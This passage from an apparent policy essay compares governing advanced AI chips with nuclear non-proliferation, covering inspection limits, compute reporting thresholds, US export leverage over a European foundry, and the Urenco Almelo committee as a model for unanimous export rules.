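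Chips would be harder to inspect than nuclear material. An inspector at an enrichment plant can take a sample and measure how much U-235 it contains, but an accelerator looks the same whether it is training a dangerous model or forecasting the weather. Governments also agree on what weapons-grade uranium is, whereas the thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations only trigger duties to report and test. Governments would have to agree on which training runs are unacceptable before an AI agency could do what the IAEA does.

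The United States also has more power over a European chip factory than it had over Urenco. The states behind Urenco could build centrifuge plants without American machines, so Washington had to rely on an understanding with them. A European foundry would need American tools, so for some years Washington could block exports without relying on European promises. That would give Europe time to write its own rules.

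The Almelo committee would be a good model for those rules. Under the EU's current export rules, the host of a European foundry could approve a sale that its partners opposed. A founding treaty could require unanimous consent for exports of advanced accelerators and allow sales only to data centers whose operators accept inspection of their largest training runs. The partners would agree to this more easily before the foundry has customers who object.
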